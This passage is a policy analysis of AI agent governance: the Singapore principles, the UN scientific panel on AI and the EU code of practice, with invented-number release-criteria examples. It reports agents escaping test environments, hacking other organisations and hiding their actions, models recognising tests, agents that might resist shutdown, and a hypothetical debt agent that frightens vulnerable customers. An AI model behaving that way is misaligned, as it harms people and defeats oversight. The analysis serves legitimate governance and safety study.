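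This example uses invented figures to show how a criterion could be matched to an agent's autonomy. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one harmful payment in 10,000. An agent that pays without review must meet that standard itself, and by the rule of three its developer would need about 30,000 trials without a harmful payment to show that it does. If a person reviews each payment and catches 90% of the harmful ones, the agent may propose one harmful payment in 1,000, and about 3,000 such trials would be enough.

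The second standard depends on how reliably the reviewer catches harmful payments. Casper and Mindermann report that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified "approval fatigue" as a weakness, because people who see many requests start approving them without looking. If the reviewer caught only half of the harmful payments, they would get through at a rate of one in 2,000, five times what the regulator had agreed to tolerate. Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, so it isn't clear how the catch rate would change over time. A release criterion that relies on human review should therefore require testing the reviewers, for example by slipping known bad payments into their queue.

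The two principles supply different amounts of what a regulator needs:

| Part of a criterion | Least privilege | Validated deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Access beyond what the task requires | Varies with the agent and its setting |
| Test method | Not set out, but fairly easy to derive | Several approaches, no required procedure |
| Pass mark | Implied: no unnecessary access | None; the deployer chooses |
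| Consequence | None | Release, restriction or withdrawal, with no fixed trigger |

Least privilege comes close to having a pass mark because it is realistic to require that an agent have no unnecessary permissions. Validated deployment needs a numerical limit on an agent's mistakes, since eliminating them all isn't realistic.

### Why the principles from computer security are the most mature

According to the companion report, convergence is strongest in the design stage, which covers least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. All three are much older than AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described least privilege as a principle of computer security in 1975, and operating systems have long had tools to restrict what a program can do. Agent developers could reuse them.

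The same is true of identity. The protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another already handle delegated permission. Researchers have proposed extending them so that an agent can prove what it is and who authorised it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests using a cryptographic standard, and the internet company Cloudflare uses parts of that standard to check signed requests from agents. However, some systems create and destroy agents too quickly for permanent identities to be practical.

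These controls are also easier to check because they belong to the ordinary software around the model. For example, a tester can verify a signature without defining good behaviour. Multi-agent stability is much harder to test because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, and companies may be reluctant to let rivals test against their products.

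A requirement can also be widely accepted before developers are able to meet it. Casper and Mindermann describe legibility as one of the best-established requirements in AI governance, with support in European, American and Chinese documents. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. A regulator that required an explanation for every decision could therefore receive thousands that are plausible but wrong.

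### Agents that work exactly as engineered

Casper and Mindermann call their findings "exploratory" and say the findings aren't a definitive framework. The companion report doesn't cover how to retire an agent safely or how to look systematically for new risks, and it leaves self-improving agents largely to future work.

The companion report's most important omission is agents that effectively pursue the wrong goals while "functioning exactly as engineered". The controls are meant for agents that attackers have compromised, that people misuse or that malfunction.

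A lender might build an agent to collect overdue debts, and the agent might learn in training that frightening vulnerable customers gets them to pay sooner. It might still use only the customer records it needs, identify itself in every message, keep complete logs and stop when told to. An inspector could then find it fully compliant with least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility, even though it harms people every day.

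Runtime assurance wouldn't necessarily help either, because it checks whether an agent still behaves as it did when the lender approved it, and this agent does. Validated deployment might reveal the problem if the testers thought to look for it, and human oversight might if reviewers looked for patterns across many messages. But both depend on a standard for how the agent should treat customers, which the ten principles don't provide.

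For alignment assurance, this gap matters more than the others. A regulator would learn from the ten principles how well people can limit, trace and stop a system, but not whether it has the goals its makers intended. The controls are still useful, since a cap on payments works against a misaligned agent as well as a faulty one. But containment is least dependable for the agents whose alignment matters most, because a capable agent with its own goals might look for ways round the controls, and Casper and Mindermann warn that it might resist being shut down.

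### Uptake since July 2026

By early December 2026, there was no clear public example of a regulator, standards body or buyer using the companion report as a standard. The report also seems to have attracted little published criticism, perhaps because few people have yet had to comply with anything based on it.

Singapore, which convened the meeting, is the most likely early user. In October, its digital ministry told parliament that existing guidelines covered the risks of agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). The government was also running trials of agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026) and considering tougher rules for some uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

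Several Singaporean projects closely match the principles. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) describes a system that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, is developing with banks and AI companies. The system would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keep records that auditors can check. GovTech is building a register of government agents and the officials responsible for them, and IMDA is exploring whether the internet's domain name system could help identify agents.

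The resemblance doesn't show that the companion report influenced any of this. Lim (2026) reported on the financial project on 3 July in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, so the project must have been under way by the time the companion report came out. More likely, both drew on ideas already in circulation, as one would expect of a report meant to identify existing practice.

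AsiaOne reports that Singapore plans to promote international standards and common testing tools for agents when it chairs ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, in 2027. Common tools could supply the test methods that most of the ten principles lack.

### Whether convergence shows what is safe or what is convenient

Companies tend to adopt controls that are cheap, that protect them from lawsuits or that customers ask for. A critic could say that if they all adopt the same control, this may show only that it was convenient.

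A calculation with invented numbers shows when the critic would be right. Suppose a company adopts a control with probability 0.8 if the control works and 0.4 if it doesn't. If five companies decide independently, their all adopting it is

(0.8 ÷ 0.4)^5 = 32

times as likely for a control that works. A regulator who started with even odds should then be about 97% confident in it. If four of the companies merely copied the first, the ratio is only 2, and the regulator's confidence should be about 67%. If the control is so convenient that companies adopt it with probability 0.9 whether or not it works, the ratio is 1, and the regulator has learned nothing, however many companies adopt it.

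The value of convergence depends on whether the adopters decided independently and whether they had to give anything up to adopt the control. Independence is doubtful in some cases, because companies hire from one another, read the same security guides and build on shared protocols. The official sources also overlap with the organisers. Casper and Mindermann cite IMDA's framework, or a case study based on it, as governance support for six of the ten principles, and IMDA staff helped to steer and write the report. This overlap isn't improper, but it makes the agreement look somewhat broader than it is.

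The companion report has a better answer to the critic on the drawbacks of controls. An agent without network access is less useful, and one that keeps asking for permission is irritating. American and Chinese companies have accepted some of these drawbacks while competing hard for customers, which suggests that they expect the controls to prevent something worse. But the losses they expect to prevent may be their own and their customers'. Convergence is weaker evidence about harms to outsiders, which companies have less reason to prevent.

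It also can't reveal a valuable control that nobody has adopted. American courts faced this problem in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that lost its barge in a 1928 storm. The tug had no working radio to receive weather forecasts, and its owners argued that most tugs didn't carry one. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

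A regulator could use the ten principles the same way. If most large developers already isolate their agents, a company that doesn't should have to explain why, and it would find it hard to claim that isolation is impossible. But matching its rivals shows only that a company meets the industry's current standard. To judge whether that standard is high enough, the regulator would need evidence on how often agents with these controls still cause harm. Casper and Mindermann list research on how well the practices work in real use as a future priority.

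## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Singapore principles have only the authority of the people who attended the meeting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much broader mandate, because the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created it and appointed its members.

Governments promised such a panel in the 2024 Global Digital Compact and settled its terms in August 2025 in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of their governments or employers. Each year they must produce one summary of existing research, and they may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", the same rule the IPCC follows.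 The panel's scope excludes military uses of AI.

### The choice of members and the vote on their appointment

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, picked 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Under the resolution, he had to look for expertise and a balance of regions and sexes. He could not pick UN employees or more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. The United States and China therefore have only two members each, although their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

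The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a vote on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and its sister forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing the nominee's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The UN's account gives no reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China (Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of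 artificial intelligence*).

At the same meeting, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The resolution contains almost nothing on these points. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and negotiators settled for vague text. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of governments sets the rules.

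Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but that may be harder to achieve. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. A company contesting a rule based on the panel's work would probably ask to see them.

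### Evidence from the panel, politics in the Dialogue

The panel describes its task as documenting "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements", along with the most urgent gaps in knowledge. Political discussion takes place in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. Governments, companies and other groups meet there for up to two days a year, and the panel presents its annual report to them.

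Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They interpret the division of labour strictly. When a reporter asked at their July 2026 press conference why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release, both declined to endorse the idea, according to a United Nations transcript. Bengio said that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Ressa said that prescriptions would be made at the Dialogue in Geneva the following week.

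That overstated the Dialogue's powers. The resolution makes it a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, and its two co-chairs write the resulting summary themselves. The Dialogue has no procedure for adopting a standard, and the panel is not allowed to recommend one.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after first meeting. Ressa put the writing time at about a month and a half. The report covers seven domains:

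- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- the management, governance and reliability of AI

This is a much wider range than that of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concentrates on frontier risks.

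The panel's report largely agrees with the International AI Safety Report on testing. It describes models that recognise tests, benchmarks that have become too easy and agents that existing methods can't assess properly. This agreement is only partly independent. The panel cites separate studies for these three points, but it relies on the International AI Safety Report elsewhere, including for its account of the evidence dilemma, and Bengio helped to lead both reports.

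The panel reports that developers design most safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a model, with no standard evaluation or outside check. The panel concludes that without independent assessment of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill".

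It also argues that when regulators test AI, "the unit of evaluation must be the deployed system", including the model's tools, environment and users. This position is close to Roel Dobbe's objection to the first International AI Safety Report, and is just as hard to apply to a general-purpose model before release.

Many laws and company policies require human oversight, but the panel finds that nobody has yet turned it into a measurable requirement that sets out when people intervene, whether they can reverse an action and who is accountable. Putting a reviewer at every step doesn't necessarily improve the outcome, so the panel would rather assign people to tasks that are uncertain, depend heavily on context or ethical judgment, or can't be checked automatically.

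The report is less cautious about policy than the co-chairs were. For example, it states that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems and "more stringent evaluations". An IPCC author would have had trouble including that statement in a summary for policymakers, which governments can edit, unlike the panel's text.

### How the panel marks confidence and disagreement

The report has no graded scale of confidence or likelihood like the IPCC's. Readers must rely on ordinary hedges such as "may" and "up to", which are less informative. In one finding, attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in "up to 84%" of attempts. That is the highest success rate, and a regulator would also want to know the typical one.

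A disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. At the press conference, Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on", which suggests something closer to unanimity. The difference matters to anyone relying on a particular sentence, because the report doesn't state how many members had to support it.

The panel lists areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs and how far it helps people make biological weapons. Its coverage of economic growth is the strongest. Published forecasts range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. The panel finds that most of the disagreement in one large survey of experts was about how labour markets would absorb AI, rather than how fast AI would advance. It offers nothing as precise on loss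 of control. A regulator can't learn from the report whether three of the 40 members or all of them consider that risk serious.

### Findings that a regulator might use

The report sets no pass marks, so none of its findings is a complete criterion. Its medical figures come closest, because a medical system often has a single defined task. For example, the panel reports that an assistant in one country's national health app was 93% accurate at first-line triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), while a comparable foreign product was 85% accurate.

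If a regulator set a pass mark of 90% accuracy, it would also need a separate limit on dangerous errors, because every error counts equally towards the percentage. Sending a patient with a cold to hospital wastes an afternoon, while sending one with meningitis home could be fatal. Over a million patients, a product with 93% accuracy would misjudge about 70,000 cases and one with 85% accuracy about 150,000, but the first could easily be the more dangerous if it made more of the dangerous errors.

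The panel's most distinctive contribution is on language. It cites research in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. The panel concludes from such findings that AI isn't ready for high-stakes use unless developers have adapted and tested it for the language and culture concerned.

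A legislator could turn this into a rule requiring separate tests in every language in which a developer offers a medical product. By the rule of three, a bound of 1% on the failure rate takes about 300 clean trials in each language. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages now have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems, and covering 1,000 would take 300,000 trials. Some results would still mislead. A system that really failed 1% of the time in every language would have a clean run in about

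1,000 × 0.99^300 ≈ 49

of them by luck alone. Scientists can do this calculation, but governments have to decide which languages justify the expense. A body with members from every region is at least likely to raise the question.

### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

The panel's second publication was a brief on a single incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It came out on 21 September, about two months after the attack. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its findings. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence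 that people will stay in control either.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This definition is usable because an inspector can test each verb. To test "stop", the inspector could order an agent to stop at 300 random points in its work. If it obeyed every time without recognising the test, the inspector could conclude that it ignores fewer than 1% of such orders. The brief sets no number for "reliably", so a government would still have to decide whether 1% was low enough.

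The panel produces its briefs quickly, and Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel issued this one as an "advance unedited version". The brief is reasonable as a warning, but it is a poor basis for a legal definition until others have reviewed it.

### From Geneva to Bridgetown

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the preliminary report came out. Co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador called it the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance (Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). The panel presented its findings, and Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, reports that participants emphasised collaboration based on science, but does not mention any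 agreement on a threshold or a test.

The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in 2027, must consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

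On 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN hosted with Barbados in Bridgetown, Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). A Chinese-language report by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, adds that he saw no single model for all countries but wanted comparable evaluations and common terms. That would fit a system in which countries use the same tests but set their own pass marks.

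The next day, he asked the Security Council for "common baselines" for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He told the Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from.

At the General Assembly's annual gathering in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. Also in September, President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief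 calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Whether a universal mandate helps or hinders

A universal mandate could help countries adopt the panel's work by reference. Most countries, as the panel points out, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and they would probably find it easier to cite a UN text in their laws than one written by an American company or a British institute.

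So far, though, the panel has produced little that a law could cite. The panel's job under the resolution is to synthesise existing research, whereas the IPCC's task force on inventories has a mandate to write methods. Governments also never approved the preliminary report, which states that it doesn't represent the views of the UN. Treaty parties could still adopt a text by the panel, but they would need one that contains instructions.

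The opposite worry is that a body answerable to every UN member can agree only on generalities. How serious this is depends on the decision rule. Suppose each person or government asked to approve a pass mark has an independent 95% chance of accepting it. The chance that all 40 members of the panel accept is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If 36 out of 40 is enough, the chance rises to about 95%. If all 193 governments must accept, it falls to about one in 20,000. The last figure is too pessimistic because real governments follow allies and trade favours, but a few holdouts can still block a pass mark far more easily under a rule of unanimity.

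The panel's first year doesn't support the stronger form of this worry. Its members don't answer to governments for what they write, and within about two months they published a harsh account of an incident at a leading American company. Ressa said that getting 40 scientists to agree pushes a text towards the centre, so consensus has probably softened some findings. But a simpler explanation for the absence of criteria is that governments asked for a summary of research and told the panel not to prescribe.

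They could change that by commissioning a manual of test methods, and the 2027 review would be an obvious occasion. The panel wrote in its preliminary report that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The Assembly can decide by majority, so a single country couldn't block the request as it could in the IPCC. The United States lost the February vote. However, Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters. If it didn't take part, its developers would have to follow the manual only where other countries made compliance a condition of selling there.

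## The EU code of practice and the laws that need criteria

The European Union already sets safety conditions for selling advanced AI models in its market. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, states developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to fulfil them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked independent experts to write the code. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, had also worked on the International AI Safety Report. The code is therefore a good test of whether such experts will write criteria when a government asks them for rules instead of a survey.

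### The duties in the AI Act

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning frontier models whose harms could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

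Developers can show compliance in several ways, which differ in legal weight. *Article 55.2*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, lets them rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

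The code carries less weight than a standard would. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The benefits to a company are mostly practical. The Commission promises signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

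The 2024 text of Article 56, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". That would have been a much fuller form of adoption by reference than letting companies choose whether to sign. Legislators amended Article 56 in 2026, and the code is still voluntary.

### How the experts drafted the code, and who signed it

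The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The nine expert chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups led the drafting of the safety chapter. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they describe nine months of work and several rounds of feedback from AI companies, civil society and other experts. The European Commission (2025) published the third draft in March with a survey for comments, and the final version came out on 10 July.

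The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties on systemic risk. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier. They also asked for regular reviews of the text, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms with no model that the safety chapter would cover. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act, but it still has to comply with the Act.

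### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risk, much like the safety frameworks many developers already had. It must then complete a four-step process before putting a model on the market.

The company first draws up its own list of risks, which must include four: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and name misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

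Next it analyses each risk by testing the model, studying how the harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

The company then compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework. If it finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the process before proceeding.

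The testing requirements respond to many of the weaknesses that the consensus reports describe. Testers must use methods that minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, and must try as hard to draw out dangerous capabilities as a plausible attacker would. They must also ensure that the results are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, which they can show, for example, by documenting how the test differs from real use. Outside evaluators must take part unless the company looks for qualified ones and can't find any, or the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. Samwald and colleagues suggest that testers will usually need at least 20 working days, which would rule out the rushed evaluation that a company might prefer shortly before a launch.

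One requirement looks stronger than it is. The company must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 1% of a model's answers are dangerous, the chance that five random samples include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%.

With 300 samples, the chance would be about 95%. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and would need to for rare failures.

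### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The developer sets the acceptance criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define "tiers" of risk based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers and why they keep the risk acceptable. It must add a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

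These demands improve the form of a criterion without setting its content. Suppose two companies measure biological risk by how much a model raises novices' success rate on a harmless stand-in task. One company sets its tier at 5 percentage points and the other at 15, and both subtract a safety margin of 3, which leaves thresholds of 2 and 12. (The figures are invented.) If each has a model that raises the success rate by 8 points, the first company must add safeguards before release, while the second can release its model as it is. Both have followed the code, provided each has justified its tier.

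The AI Office can still judge whether the tiers are measurable, whether the tests were good enough, and whether the company followed its own framework. It also receives every signatory's unredacted framework, so it could ask the second company why it tolerates three times as much uplift as its rival. Such comparisons might gradually produce a common pass mark, although companies could converge on a lenient one.

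Judging the justification itself is harder, because an official who thinks that 15 points is too many needs a reason, and the code doesn't provide one. The timing is also awkward. A company must normally submit its report on a model by the day it puts the model on the market, but may submit the full version up to 15 working days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The AI Office can act against a model already on sale, but companies don't need its approval before they start selling.

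The code's nearest equivalent to an outside pass mark for dangerous capabilities is a comparison with older models. A company can skip some requirements if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and shows no other sign of greater danger. Any model on the market before the code came out can serve as the reference, if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This is convenient, but it assumes, without requiring proof, that the older models were safe enough.

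Samwald and colleagues were more precise about security. A company must protect its model against attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A regulator could test this by hiring such a team to try to steal the model.

| Part of a criterion | Dangerous capabilities | Theft of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Four compulsory risks, defined in the code | Unauthorised access, copying or release |
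| Test method | State-of-the-art evaluations, usually with outsiders | Simulated attacks and security reviews |
| Pass mark | Tiers chosen by the developer | Protection against an attacker that the code describes |
| Consequence | No release until the developer finds the risk acceptable | The same |

The contrast suggests that the experts could set a pass mark where they had long experience of the danger. Security specialists know roughly what a well-funded criminal group can do, but nobody knows nearly as well how many attacks a given amount of biological uplift would cause. Another possible explanation is political, since a voluntary code needs signatures and a strict limit on capabilities might have driven companies away. The chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but don't say whether they considered common limits. Either way, several people who knew the evidence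 well and had a mandate to write rules left the most important number to the companies.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers set their own limits, since they know their models best and a fixed limit might have been out of date within a year. Feakins, Habli and Morgan's defence of goal-setting regulation supports the same approach. But under such regulation the regulator sets the goal, and here the goal is only that risks be "acceptable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. That seems right about testing, which makes the lack of a definition of "acceptable" more noticeable.

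### What "state of the art" does in place of a citation

The safety chapter doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report. The only outside expert report it names, as an example of relevant guidance, is a study by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting AI models from theft. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 don't set a pass mark either, because they mainly explain which models and companies the duties cover.

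Instead, the chapter repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best. So a company can't defend a weak test by saying that its rivals use it too, which was roughly the tugboat owners' defence in the *T.J. Hooper* case.

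Under this wording, a consensus report can affect what developers must do even if the code doesn't name it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models regularly recognise tests, so a developer that ignored the problem in a later evaluation would struggle to call its methods state of the art. The AI Office could cite the report as evidence, and the developer could respond with newer research. The duty therefore stays current while the text of the code is fixed, and experts can influence the duty without having the power to rewrite the code.

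The drawback is that a developer has to predict what the AI Office will regard as the forefront of research, and officials may disagree among themselves. The phrase also governs methods rather than outcomes. A developer might use the best existing test, learn that it can't rule out a dangerous capability, and still have to decide whether to release the model.

Expert reports could also enter the code's process at the first step, when a company lists possible risks. The company must take into account information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the AI Office endorsed the International AI Safety Report, signatories would have to consider its findings. This modest form of adoption by reference would suit a survey of risks well. It would also fit Article 56, under which the AI Office must take "international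 approaches" into account when it encourages the drafting of codes (Springlex, *Article 56 Codes of practice*).

### The AI Act's own scientific panel

The Act also created a panel of scientists with a formal role in enforcement. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years, and the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk. The members include Bengio and two other drafters of the safety chapter.

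The panel advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models, so it could help to develop the test methods that the code leaves open. It can also issue a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, it can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should be subject to the stricter duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

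*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, so 31 members could issue one over the objections of the other 29. To request information from a developer, the member leading the work needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse. Members may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish their declarations of interest, which the UN panel's members don't have to do.

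An alert requires only "reason to suspect", not a finding that a model is unsafe. This low standard of proof is appropriate for opening an inquiry but would be a weak basis for banning a product. The scientists don't have to agree on a pass mark, only that a particular model deserves a closer look. That is much easier for a committee to decide, and the decision can have legal consequences within weeks, without waiting for the next edition of a report.

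Members can also take part in that closer look, because the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) let the Commission appoint them directly to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure, including any access that the developer's own staff have. It can also tell the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

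According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's notice doesn't mention an alert.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

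The EU began by asking AI companies for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models.

The first serious cases concern the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped from test environments and hacked into other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Office then sent them formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, though officially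 it was still assessing the companies' replies.

It isn't clear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies here. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

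The code gives some support to the Commission's position. Both companies signed it, agreeing to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the law behind it. If a court upheld the exemption, the companies might have violated the code but not the law.

Even a successful prosecution might reveal little about how much risk is acceptable. Hardly anyone would defend an agent hacking another company during a test, so the Commission wouldn't need to decide exactly where the limit lies. A better test would be a case in which a company followed its own framework exactly and released a model the AI Office considered too dangerous.

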